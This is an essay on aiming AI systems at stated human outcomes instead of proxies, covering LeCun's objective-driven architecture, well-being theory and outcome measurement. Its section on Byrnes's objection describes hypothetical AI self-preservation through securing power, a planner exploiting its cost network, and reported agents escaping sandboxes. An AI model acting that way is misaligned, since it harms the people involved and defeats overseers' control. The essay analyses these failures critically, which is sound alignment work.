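# Designing AI systems to pursue a stated human outcome instead of a proxy metric

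## What it means to aim an AI system at a human outcome

Designers build many AI systems to help people but train them on something easier to count, such as clicks, app openings or approval ratings, hoping the benefit will follow. The alternative is to state the human benefit first, find a way to measure it, and build the system to pursue it as directly as the data allow.

An app for people with high blood pressure might use a learning algorithm to decide, several times a day, whether to send a notification suggesting a short walk. The notification may lead the user to open the app, and opening the app may lead to a walk. Enough walks over some months may lower the user's blood pressure, which makes a stroke or heart attack less likely and so means more years in good health. Each step leads to the next only some of the time. Some users open the app but don't walk, others walk without ever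 opening it, and a few walk every day but see their blood pressure barely change.

The *outcome* is the change in a person's life or health that the designers want the system to bring about, which here is more healthy years. A *measure*, such as a cuff reading or a questionnaire score, is a procedure that yields a number for the outcome or for something standing in for it. A *proxy* is a measured quantity that a developer optimises or reports in place of the outcome. App openings, walks and blood pressure can all be proxies. Doctors also treat blood pressure as a *surrogate*, a proxy that should predict a treatment's effect on the outcome. Researchers can test that by checking whether treatments that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. These terms describe roles, so a project with two years of funding might reasonably state lower blood pressure as its outcome and rely on existing medical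 evidence to link that to more healthy years.

A *reward* is a number that a learning system receives after an action and learns to increase. For example, it could be 1 if the user opens the app within half an hour of a notification and 0 otherwise. The *objective function* is the formula that scores results, which the system tries to maximize, or minimize if lower scores are better. For this app, it could be the sum of a month's rewards, or the user's average daily steps minus a small penalty for each notification. A *guardrail* is a limit the system must obey no matter how much breaking it would improve the main objective, such as no more than four notifications a day and none at night.

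These definitions don't require the reward to be related to the outcome. An algorithm that receives a reward of 1 for every opening will learn to send whichever messages get the most openings, even if those are frightening messages about heart attacks.

Designers mostly know this but still settle for the early links, for understandable reasons. An opening happens within minutes of the notification, so the algorithm can learn from it the same day, and the server logs it at almost no cost. Openings also provide much more data. An app that makes four decisions a day collects 360 results per user in three months, compared with perhaps one meaningful change in blood pressure, which also reflects salt, sleep and any new prescription. A company that sells advertising or subscriptions also earns money from use, so it already tracks openings closely. Nobody there would notice a prevented stroke, but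 they would notice within a week if openings fell.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it used to indicate once people or machines start treating it as a target. Openings may have been a decent sign of interest in walking before anyone tried to raise them. How quickly a proxy diverges from an outcome under this pressure depends on how the two are mathematically related.

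### Two meanings of "objective-driven AI"

In its broad sense, "objective-driven AI" covers any system whose builders start from a stated outcome and work back to what the system optimises. The system can use any technique, and could be a notification algorithm, a ranking formula for a social media feed or a chatbot.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, uses the phrase in the narrow sense, for one particular architecture. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he proposed building AI systems designed so that they can act only to pursue goals people have set for them, and only within guardrails. This is close to the most literal version of the broad idea that anyone has proposed, because the objective is a separate component of the machine, and the machine evaluates it every time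 it acts.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, of which four do the work that matters here. A perception module turns sensor signals into an estimate of the current state of the world. A world model predicts the state that would follow from a proposed action. A cost module converts a state into a single number, the agent's "discomfort", and an actor module searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. (The other two are a short-term memory and a "configurator" that sets up the rest for the task at hand.) LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, divides the cost by purpose. The task cost measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs are immutable safety terms, and they apply to every state along the way. In symbols, the machine looks for the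 actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ that minimise

$$C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $f$ is the world model. One consequence of adding the terms up is easy to miss. A guardrail inside a sum is a price, and it works as a true limit only if the penalty for crossing it is larger than anything the machine could save on the task.

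*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (November 2026) provides a practical example of a single planning step. The user states the planner's goal as an image of how things should look at the end.

1. An image encoder converts the current view and the goal image into embeddings, which are numerical summaries. Each consists of 256 patches with 1,280 numbers per patch.
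2. The planner generates candidate action sequences by the cross-entropy method: it draws a batch at random, keeps the best scorers, and draws the next batch near those.
3. The world model predicts the embedding that each sequence would end in.
4. The cost is the average squared difference between the predicted embedding and the goal's embedding, so 327,680 comparisons become one number. Guardrail costs, in LeCun's scheme, would enter here as extra terms.
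5. The machine carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, observes the new state, and plans again.

Engineers have long called this loop model-predictive control. It is useful for pursuing a stated outcome because the target is easy to change. With the encoder and the world model fixed, a new goal image is enough to make the next plan pursue a different goal. An algorithm trained to increase app openings has that aim built into its parameters, so a developer who wants a different aim has to change the reward and retrain it.

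A blood pressure coach built this way would need a world model that predicts a person's blood pressure three months ahead under different patterns of prompts. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, mentions treating patients as one use for such models, but the working examples are far more modest.

### Where LeCun's programme stands in 2026

After about 12 years running AI research at Meta, LeCun left to found AMI Labs, a company based on this approach. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported a seed round of $1 billion, and *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) put it at $1.03 billion. AMI Labs still describes the goal in the old terms, as systems that plan actions to accomplish a task subject to safety guardrails, and it lists healthcare among the intended applications.

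The research has moved from a proposal to working prototypes. *VJEPA* (2026) describes LeCun's original proposal as a blueprint with no concrete training objective or learning algorithm. It also cites later work in which a model pretrained on internet video, with a little extra training on actions, controlled a robot handling objects in tasks it had not been specifically trained for. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of such planners "promising yet still limited".

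One of the limits is that the obvious task cost is a proxy, even when the goal is a picture and nobody disputes what it shows. The encoder and world model learn to predict what comes next over short stretches, and the planner then uses distance between embeddings as its cost. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) points out that planning requires ranking possible futures by progress towards the goal. In a maze, a spot just across a wall from the exit can look very close to it and still be a long walk away. *Progress-JEPA* addresses this by extracting a signal of progress from recorded demonstrations and, for tasks such as navigation and reaching, planning on that signal.

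### Byrnes's objection

No one can directly observe whether a life is going better. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this kind of difficulty in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the 2022 paper in which LeCun set out the architecture at length. Byrnes accepts that the design might lead to very capable machines, but objects to how the paper handles the "intrinsic cost", the hard-wired part of the cost module that determines what the machine ultimately minimises. LeCun's paper suggests ingredients for this cost, including pain, hunger, curiosity, human company, praise from humans and joy in people nearby, but it gives no code and no detailed argument that a machine with these drives would be controllable or kind.

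Some of the ingredients seem counterproductive. If a machine minimises hunger, meaning a low battery, and predicts that people might decline to recharge it, then plans that secure its own power supply will score well. Byrnes argues that removing hunger from the list would not help much, because control over resources is useful for almost any goal, including a harmless one like designing a better solar cell. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence.

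The kinder ingredients have a different problem. The paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. Human raters score video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether people nearby are experiencing joy and whether someone is praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the scores, and the engineers then freeze it and install it in the cost module. Byrnes imagines people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, delirious and thanking the machine. The network might well give this scene a top score. Byrnes finds no strong reason in the design to think the machine would not bring the scene about, and says some failure of this general type seems likely, though not that this one is certain.

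The example illustrates a general problem with search. The frozen network is reliable only for scenes like those the raters labelled, and the critic, a trained module that forecasts future cost, is reliable only near past experience. A planner searches an enormous range of possible actions for the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to choose actions whose cost these modules underestimate. This is Goodhart's law, driven here by the planner's optimisation. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that behaviour cannot drift, but this also prevents its mistakes from being corrected. The problem is not limited to LeCun's design. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes made the same case against a proposal for agents that learn by reinforcement.

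Byrnes's guess may be wrong in its details. Byrnes assumes the cost module scores video frames, but in LeCun's paper it receives the perception module's estimate of the world. That might make it harder to fool with odd images, but a fixed cost would then depend on a representation that may keep changing as the rest of the machine learns.

LeCun answers that people already know how to write objectives for powerful entities. His 2024 slides compare the task to making laws and propose solving alignment by trial and error in sandboxes, which are sealed-off test environments. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of the guardrails he has in mind, from empathy and subservience to humans down to low-level rules such as "Don't run people over". Low-level rules are probably a good way to prevent harms that someone can list in advance, but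 they do little to define a benefit, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write the term for empathy. LeCun nearly concedes this in his slides, which list learning the cost modules among the problems still to solve.

LeCun has not become more worried since. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including OpenAI agents hacking the company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." His answer is a fair argument for better sandboxes, but it also describes how agents behave when their objective is badly specified.

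*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post on the same 2022 paper, offers a more promising answer. A machine that plans explicitly has a predicted future in memory before it acts, so an overseer could check that prediction for catastrophic states and block the plan. That would be an advantage over a network that goes straight from input to action. It depends on people being able to decode the world model's internal states, and on the modules staying separate during training, which the post treats as an open question. The post also notes that LeCun doesn't specify what the guardrails would contain.

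Byrnes anticipates the further defence that a vision paper sketches everything, and the cost module is one more detail to fill in later. This seems reasonable for a blood pressure app, whose developers can write a crude cost function, watch what happens to a few hundred users, and revise it. But Byrnes has in mind machines capable of human-level scientific research, and compares building one without a worked-out cost function to engineering a new intelligent species and leaving for later whether it will care about people. Much of the disagreement with LeCun is about whether mistakes in the cost function will show up early enough to correct easily.

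An explicit objective is often worth having in the systems people use today. A clinician or a regulator can read it and object to it, and a developer can change it without rebuilding everything else. But someone still has to decide what it should contain. If the developers of the walking app wrote "openings within half an hour" into a cost module of LeCun's design, the app would plan for openings and probably get more of them than before.

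## Stating the outcome and whose it is

"Help people be more active" sounds like an outcome, but it gives a developer no way to tell whether an app has succeeded. An app that persuaded a few marathon runners to add a lap every January would qualify. A usable outcome statement has to say whose life should change, which state of that life, by how much, by when, compared with what, and how people should share the gains. For the walking app, one version might be:

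*Among adults with high blood pressure who exercise for less than 150 minutes a week, raise weekly exercise by an average of at least 30 minutes, six months after they install the app, compared with similar people who receive only usual care, with people who live alone gaining no less than the others.*

Each of these choices leaves something out.

| Part of the statement | Choice | What it excludes |
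|---|---|---|
| Whose outcome | Inactive adults with high blood pressure | People who already exercise, and relatives who take over the chores during the walks |
| Which state | Minutes of exercise | Sleep, diet, company, enjoyment, and blood pressure itself |
| How much | 30 minutes a week on average | A gain of ten minutes, which might mean a lot to someone who struggles with stairs |
| By when | Six months | A burst of walking that fades after a fortnight, but also benefits that take years to appear |
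| Compared with what | Similar people receiving usual care | Extra walking that would have happened anyway because spring arrived |
| Shared how | People living alone gain no less | An app that raises the average by helping only the people who are easiest to help |

The rule about sharing exists because very different results can have the same average. If one version of the app adds 30 minutes to everyone's week, and another adds 300 minutes to one user in ten and nothing to the rest, both raise the average by 30 minutes. Developers who care about the difference can require a minimum gain for some group, as above, or give more weight to a minute gained by an inactive person than to one gained by an active person, though neither decision is purely technical.

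Researchers running a clinical trial have to write most of this down in advance. *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease* (Shwayder, Dodson and colleagues, 2025) describes RESILIENT, a trial of a home exercise programme with an app, a fitness tracker and weekly counselling. Its 400 patients were 65 or older and had narrowed heart arteries. The main outcome was how far they could walk in six minutes after three months, compared with usual care, and the researchers counted a gain of 25 metres as meaningful. The programme failed by that standard because it raised the distance only slightly.

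### Three accounts of a better life

The developers put exercise in the statement because they expect it to make users' lives better. Philosophers disagree about what "better" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out three standard theories. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. According to desire theories, it goes well when the person gets what they want. According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

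The theories lead to different advice for Martin, an imaginary user. He is 70, has high blood pressure, and most enjoys spending an afternoon watching old films. For years he has wanted to walk across England alone, although he finds the training miserable and expects the walk to be miserable too. He has few friends left and says he doesn't miss them. The coach can send him one message at two o'clock.

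A hedonist coach would let him watch his film, unless walking would give him enough pleasant years to outweigh the unpleasant afternoons. A coach that followed his desires would tell him to train. A coach using an objective list of what is good for people might suggest the walking group that meets at the library, on the grounds that health and company are good for him even if he doesn't want to join and wouldn't enjoy it.

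All three theories have awkward cases, some of which resemble design problems. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while they lay plugged in, without actually writing one. Many people say they would refuse to use it, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. People could object to a coach that made Martin feel fit without making him fitter for the same reason.

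Derek Parfit argued against simple desire theories of well-being by imagining a free drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving for itself every morning. If well-being were just the sum of satisfied desires, starting on the drug would be good for you, because it would give you one more desire to satisfy each day. An app that makes users crave keeping up a daily streak, and then lets them satisfy that craving, works in much the same way. One way to repair the theory is to give priority to desires about how one's life goes as a whole. But an orphan brought up in a monastery may want to remain a monk only because he has no idea what a gardener's life is like. Asking what he would want if he knew more helps, though in practice somebody else has to guess the answer.

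Critics call objective lists elitist because they let a stranger decide what is good for Martin. Some defenders reply that the listed goods benefit only people who want or enjoy them. Others add autonomy to the list.

A developer often doesn't need to settle this dispute. Someone whose chest pain stops them climbing the stairs is suffering, wants to climb the stairs, and is in poor health, so treating the pain helps them according to every theory. The choice of theory matters more when the target is broader, such as "a better life".

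### What people do and what they want

Economists came to favour desire theories partly because pleasure is hard to measure and choices are visible. They treated choices as evidence of what people want, and most online platforms treat clicks and viewing time the same way. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that this can badly mislead a company even when its only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest absent-mindedly finish a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves them, and refills the bowl. The same inference would probably be safe if the bowl had held salad.

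In their model a user looks at items one at a time, and an impulsive self and a considered self share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability $p$ the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay, looking ahead to what the rest of the visit is likely to be worth. While its interest lasts, it gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item, and after each item its interest continues with probability $q$. Each item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected length of a visit, $T$, and the considered self's expected net gain, $S$, are

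$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The terms containing $q$ cover the part of the visit that the user finds worthwhile, and those containing $p$ cover the part where the user has had enough but keeps scrolling. If $S$ would be negative, the considered self stays away and $T$ drops to zero.

Suppose $\bar v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$. With no impulsive pull ($p = 0$), a visit lasts 10 items and the user gains 5. At $p = 0.8$, it lasts 14 items and the user gains only 1. At $p = 5/6$, it lasts 15 items and the user gains nothing. With any more pull, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in its impulsive pull, visits are always longest at the level of pull where the user gains nothing.

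But a visit of 15 items could also mean that the content holds the user's considered interest for longer. With $q$ at about 0.93 and no impulsive pull, the visit is just as long and the gain is 7.5. A company that sees only the length of visits can't tell these situations apart. Impulsive appeal can also leave the user better off, if the items that are hardest to put down are also more worthwhile. For example, if $\bar v$ rises steadily from 1.5 to 1.9 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the user's gain climbs from 5 at $p = 0$ to 6 at $p = 0.5$, then falls to zero at around $p = 0.9$.

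The model assumes that users can estimate what a visit is worth to them. It also assumes that the considered self's preferences should take priority, which is a common moral choice but not the only possible one. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports that some opponents of paternalism reply that perhaps people just really like brownies and fudge.

Still, the warning applies to the walking app. Someone who opens it forty times might be planning walks or anxiously protecting a streak. The outcome statement should name a state that users would endorse on reflection, and the developers will have to ask them about it, perhaps with a questionnaire, because the logs won't record it.

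### Who sets the target

The simplest approach is for developers to choose one outcome for everybody. This makes users easy to compare and lets an algorithm pool their data. Developers of walking apps usually choose step count. In *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023) object that algorithms trained this way assume everyone wants as many steps as possible. In *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, Alberts adds that step counts reduce health to one kind of movement and fail people for whom a high count is impossible or undesirable.

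The assumption seems to be wrong more in its details than in its general direction. Mandyam and colleagues surveyed 209 American adults, of whom 51% got less than the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week and 76% said they would like to change their activity levels, but they differed widely in what they thought would motivate them. The researchers propose that the algorithm still predict steps but score the results by each user's own rule, such as credit for approaching 8,000 steps with a deduction for too many notifications. The algorithm still learns from everyone how notifications affect walking. In a simulation, notifying people constantly produced more steps than notifying them only when they were below their goal, but it scored worse under the users' own rules. The researchers had built the dislike of notifications into the simulation, so this shows that the method can respect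 a stated goal, not that real users would be better off. Real goals are also often vague ("I want to feel healthier in my body") and change over time.

Clinicians have had a way to put numbers on personal goals since 1968, when Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman published *goal attainment scaling*. A patient and a trained interviewer agree on a goal and describe five possible results in advance, from −2 (much worse than expected) through 0 (as expected) to +2 (much better). *Use of Goal Attainment Scaling to Measure Educational and Rehabilitation Improvements* recommends that each scale track a single variable, such as distance or frequency. At follow-up they pick the description that fits. McGarrigle and Rockwood (2020), in *The responsiveness of goal attainment scaling using just one goal*, give the formula that combines several goals:

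$$\text{score} = 50 + \frac{10\sum w_i x_i}{\sqrt{(1-\rho)\sum w_i^2 + \rho\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the result on goal $i$, $w_i$ is how much that goal matters to the patient, and $\rho$ is the assumed correlation between goals, which researchers conventionally set at 0.3. The denominator adjusts for the number of goals and their weights.

Suppose Martin wants to manage an eight-mile walk, and cares half as much about sleeping through the night four times a week. After three months he has done better than expected on the walk (+1) and worse on sleep (−1). His score is

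$$50 + \frac{10\,(2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1))}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 9}} \approx 54.$$

With equal weights, the two results would cancel out and he would score 50. For a patient with one goal, the formula reduces to $50 + 10x$.

RESILIENT used the one-goal version alongside its walking test, and the programme looked better. Similar shares of patients reached their goals, 80.5% with the programme and 77.6% with usual care, but 52.6% exceeded their goals with the programme, compared with 34.2% with usual care. The programme group's average score was 3.6 points higher. Patients rated their own progress and presumably knew whether they had exercised with a therapist, which may have inflated the programme's results, although the assistants who helped them did not know.

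The gains also varied between groups of patients. Those who already had trouble with everyday tasks scored 10.8 points higher than similar patients in usual care, while those living alone scored 1.6 points lower. The second result could easily be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −8.0 to 4.7, but a rule about sharing the gains would make a developer look for differences like this.

A blood pressure app would target something these patients seldom named when asked for their goals. More than 80% of them had high blood pressure, yet fewer than 1% of goals concerned blood pressure or cholesterol. Most patients wanted to walk more, lose weight, get less breathless, or enjoy themselves. They may well still have cared about blood pressure as a way to avoid a stroke.

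Personal goals have weaknesses as targets too. *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* lists the main criticisms, including subjective scoring, goals that are too easy or clinically irrelevant, and unequal steps between levels. An AI coach that helped users write their goals could raise its scores by steering them towards easy goals. Using a single goal also makes a trial less sensitive. When McGarrigle and Rockwood reanalysed a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, clinicians' ratings of several goals per patient showed a benefit that their ratings of one goal did not.

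Even the meaning of a score of 50 varies. In *Study protocol for The GOAL Trial*, which concerns frail people with kidney disease, it means that patients have met their goals. Budgett, Demnitz-King and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring what matters*, use it to mean no change since the start. They studied 302 pairs, each made up of a person with dementia and a family carer, and found near-perfect agreement between the families' and the facilitators' ratings, though both ratings came from the same conversation. Scores correlated only weakly with changes in quality of life (0.14 to 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match). Budgett and colleagues think this is because personal goals capture things that general questionnaires miss. It might also be that meeting a goal often does little for the rest of a person's life. The researchers recommend using the scores alongside standard measures, which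 seems right whichever explanation is correct.

A *core outcome set* is a short list of outcomes that every trial in some area of health should report. It is a middle option between letting one developer choose the outcome and setting a separate goal for every user. Patients, clinicians and researchers usually agree on the list over several rounds of voting. Reilly and colleagues published one in 2020 for people with dementia living at home. The World Economic Forum's *Meaningful Outcomes Determine the Winners of the Health AI Race* (2026) similarly proposes that patients and front-line staff identify the outcomes for health AI, because the people furthest from the consequences currently have too much say. A core outcome set would stop developers from reporting only the results that make their app look good. But it doesn't include the relative weight of each outcome, which an algorithm needs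 when it has to choose between better sleep and more walking.

Some of these choices affect people who will never use the app. If a public health service pays for it, taxpayers have a stake in whether it aims for the largest total gain or puts the sickest first. That kind of question suits public deliberation, in which a cross-section of citizens hears evidence and debates it before making a recommendation. Public deliberation is much less suited to deciding whether Martin should train for his walk. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose public constitutions as one way to govern AI that promotes flourishing, but they want many legitimate centres of oversight so that no single body decides what a good life is.

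### Paternalism and dependence

An AI system that pursues someone's good can end up overruling them. Laukkonen and colleagues favour building AI to support flourishing, yet warn that it turns into paternalism when designers hide their values inside the system and push users towards them. They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. (Proposals for a well-being mode in chatbots rely on much the same contrast.)

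Behavioural economists have long argued about this over nudges, such as reminders and default options, which steer people without removing any choices. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, defends testing nudges by whether people end up better off by their own judgement. He agrees that nudging is paternalistic, but considers it paternalism about means, like a GPS device that picks the route after the driver has picked the destination. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his tablets but forgets, so he is glad of his doctor's text messages, which almost nobody would object to.

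Mary is a harder case. Her employer could enrol her by default in a cheap health plan or an expensive one, and she would come to prefer whichever it chose. Both plans pass the test, because it only rules out options she would dislike. Sunstein says that to choose between them, the designer has to ask directly which plan would be better for her welfare, or look at what well-informed people actively choose. Asking about her welfare brings back the dispute over whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or objective goods.

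The economist Robert Sugden objects that few people see themselves as having a self-control problem for nudges to fix, and that appealing to "latent" preferences is plainly paternalistic. In reply, Sunstein cites a survey of about 200 people in which 70% said they had some issue with self-control. This is weak evidence, because the question began with the statement that many people have such issues, and because people can admit to a problem without asking an app to solve it.

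AI makes the disagreement more pressing. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an AI told to improve well-being in a liberal spirit would not necessarily protect autonomy, and treats nudging as a small-scale version of the same problem. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, is more hopeful, and argues that AI "choice engines" could correct people's biases while leaving them free to choose. In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critic answers that the greatest danger of such an engine is that it works. Liberals such as Mill defended free choice partly because people usually know their own interests best, and that defence weakens if a machine knows them better. People's approval afterwards also proves little when a system can change what they want, because a coach that adapts to each user for months might win approval for whatever habits it instilled.

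Consent given in advance is a better safeguard, if users can withdraw it. It also covers people who would rather not decide. Martin may be happy to let the coach choose when he trains, and Sunstein argues that respecting a preference not to choose avoids paternalism. An opinion about what is good for Martin doesn't settle what the app may do to him. The developers might be right that he needs company, but it could still be wrong for them to nag him about the walking group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose any interference with how people live.

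Alberts worries that apps relying on streaks, badges and guilt-inducing messages treat people as subjects to steer, even when users share the app's goal. The new behaviour may last only as long as people keep using the app, and many give up such apps within weeks. Alberts would have designers teach skills that users can keep using without the app, so that falling use might be a sign of success.

This is a position paper with no trial behind it, and developers can't tell from usage logs whether someone who uses an app less has formed a habit or lost interest. Some help should also be permanent. Luke's tablets work just as well if a text message reminds him for the rest of his life, so respecting him doesn't require weaning him off the messages. The argument is stronger for exercise, and developers could act on it by moving the deadline in the outcome statement to two months after the notifications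 stop and counting the minutes of exercise then. A company that earns money from daily use would have little reason to agree. Alberts suggests paid subscriptions with a planned "graduation" phase, which would at least let the company charge for helping people leave.

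## Measuring the outcome

The walking app's developers want users to be exercising 30 more minutes a week six months after installing it. To find out whether they are, the developers could take the minutes from a fitness tracker, test how far people can walk, search medical records, send questions to users' phones during the day, or hand out a questionnaire at the end. These methods will often give different results, because each measures something slightly different and is prone to different errors.

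| Source | What it captures | Delay | Burden on the user | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, such as a wrist tracker or home blood pressure cuff | Movement, sleep, pulse, blood pressure | Seconds to a day | Low, if the user remembers to wear or use it | Trackers miss some kinds of exercise, and a tracker left in a drawer looks like a day in bed |
| Clinical test, such as a six-minute walk or a urine test | Fitness or body chemistry on one day | Days to weeks | High, since it takes a visit or a sample | The day may be unusual, and people get better at a test with practice |
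| Administrative record, such as a hospital admission or insurance claim | Contact with the health system, and its cost | Weeks to months | None | Sick people who get no care don't appear, and staff choose codes with billing in mind |
| Momentary self-report, a question on the phone | What the user is feeling or doing now | Minutes | Small each time, but it adds up | People skip questions when they are busy or upset |
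| Validated questionnaire | The user's own judgement of recent weeks, or of life as a whole | Weeks to months | A few minutes | Faulty memory, today's mood, flattering answers, shifting standards |

An algorithm that adjusts its messages every day can learn only from the phone's sensors and the questions it displays, so developers have to test whether these quick measurements predict the results that take longer to appear. For well-being, those later results usually come from questionnaires, three of which are especially well known.

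The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements about life as a whole, such as "I am satisfied with my life". People rate their agreement from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35, and decide for themselves which parts of life count. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 covers mood, energy and interest over the past two weeks. Researchers add up its five answers, each from 0 to 5, and multiply by four to get a score out of 100. The PERMA-Profiler, by Julie Butler and Margaret Kern, has 23 questions, most of them about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

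Choosing a questionnaire partly commits developers to a view of what well-being is, often without their noticing. The WHO-5 is close to hedonism and the PERMA-Profiler to an objective list, while the Satisfaction with Life Scale lets people judge their lives by their own standards. If Martin hated every training session for his walk across England, his WHO-5 score might fall for months while his satisfaction with his life rose. Developers could then report that their AI coach had harmed or helped him, depending on which questionnaire they used.

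### Noise and sample size

A measure is *valid* if it captures what it is supposed to capture, and *reliable* if it gives consistent results when nothing has changed. A tracker that counts washing up as walking may give Martin the same wrong number every day, which makes it reliable but not valid. Statisticians define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and not from random error:

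$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of people's true scores and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the error. For questionnaires, researchers often estimate $\rho$ with *Cronbach's alpha*, which is high when a person's answers to related questions tend to agree.

Random error doesn't bias the average difference between two groups in a trial, but it makes a real difference harder to see. Suppose a coach truly raises life satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a small effect. The developers want an 80% chance of detecting it (the trial's *power*) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if the coach does nothing. They need roughly

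$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2 \rho}$$

people in each arm, where $d$ is the true effect in standard deviations. With a perfect measure, that is about 390 per arm. With a reliability of 0.7, the extra noise spreads the scores out by a factor of about 1.2, so the same benefit looks like 0.17 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 560. Measuring everyone twice and averaging would bring this down to about 480, provided the errors on the two occasions are independent. None of this helps if the questionnaire is about the wrong thing.

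### LowSalt4Life

A small trial of a diet app shows how much a result can depend on the measure. Dorsch, Cornellier and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)*, studied 50 adults taking medication for high blood pressure. For eight weeks, 24 of them used an app that detected when they arrived home or entered a restaurant or grocery store, and sent a message pointing them to less salty food. The other 26 received the usual dietary advice. The researchers measured sodium intake in several ways, and found these average changes in milligrams a day:

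| Measure of sodium | App | No app | Difference | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from one morning urine sample | −462 | +381 | −843 | 0.03 |
| All urine collected over 24 hours | −637 | −322 | −315 | 0.47 |
| Recall of the past day's food | −1,537 | −233 | −1,304 | 0.07 |
| Questionnaire on usual diet | −1,553 | −515 | −1,038 | 0.01 |

Collecting all of a person's urine for a day is the more direct method, because most of the sodium people eat leaves the body in urine. But it is inconvenient, and people who give up leave gaps in the data. Dorsch and colleagues therefore chose a morning "spot" sample as their main measure and used a formula to estimate daily sodium from it. By that measure the app worked, but the full-day collection showed no significant difference.

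I don't think the numbers show that the app passed the poor test and failed the good one.

The app group's sodium fell by both measures, and fell further by the full collection. Most of the difference between the two measures comes from the comparison group, whose sodium rose by the spot samples and fell by the full collection. The reported standard deviations also imply wide 95% confidence intervals for the app's effect. The interval runs from a cut of about 80 mg to a cut of 1,610 mg by the spot estimate, and from a cut of 1,170 mg to a rise of 540 mg by the full collection, so a true cut of 400 mg would fit both.

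The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its planners expected a difference of 900 mg between the groups and a standard deviation of 1,200 mg, but changes in the full collection had a standard deviation of about 1,500 mg. With that much variation, the formula above gives a requirement of about 44 people per group to detect a 900 mg difference.

The largest differences were in what people said they ate, which makes those differences suspect. Participants knew whether they had the app, and app users had spent eight weeks learning which foods are salty, so they may have remembered or described their meals differently. The app group's recalled intake also started about 1,250 mg higher than the comparison group's, and unusually high readings tend to fall on a second measurement even if nothing has changed.

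Blood pressure, which is closer to what patients need, fell by 7.5 mmHg with the app and by 0.7 mmHg without it. That benefit would be worthwhile if real, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.12). Dorsch and colleagues called for a larger trial, and LowSalt4Life 2 followed.

### Errors that more participants won't fix

People who are doing badly often stop answering surveys. Suppose half the walking app's users gain 40 minutes of exercise a week and half gain nothing, for a true average of 20. If 80% of the people who gained answer the final survey, but only 40% of the others do, the average among those who answer is about 27 minutes. Recruiting ten times as many users would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 7 minutes too high.

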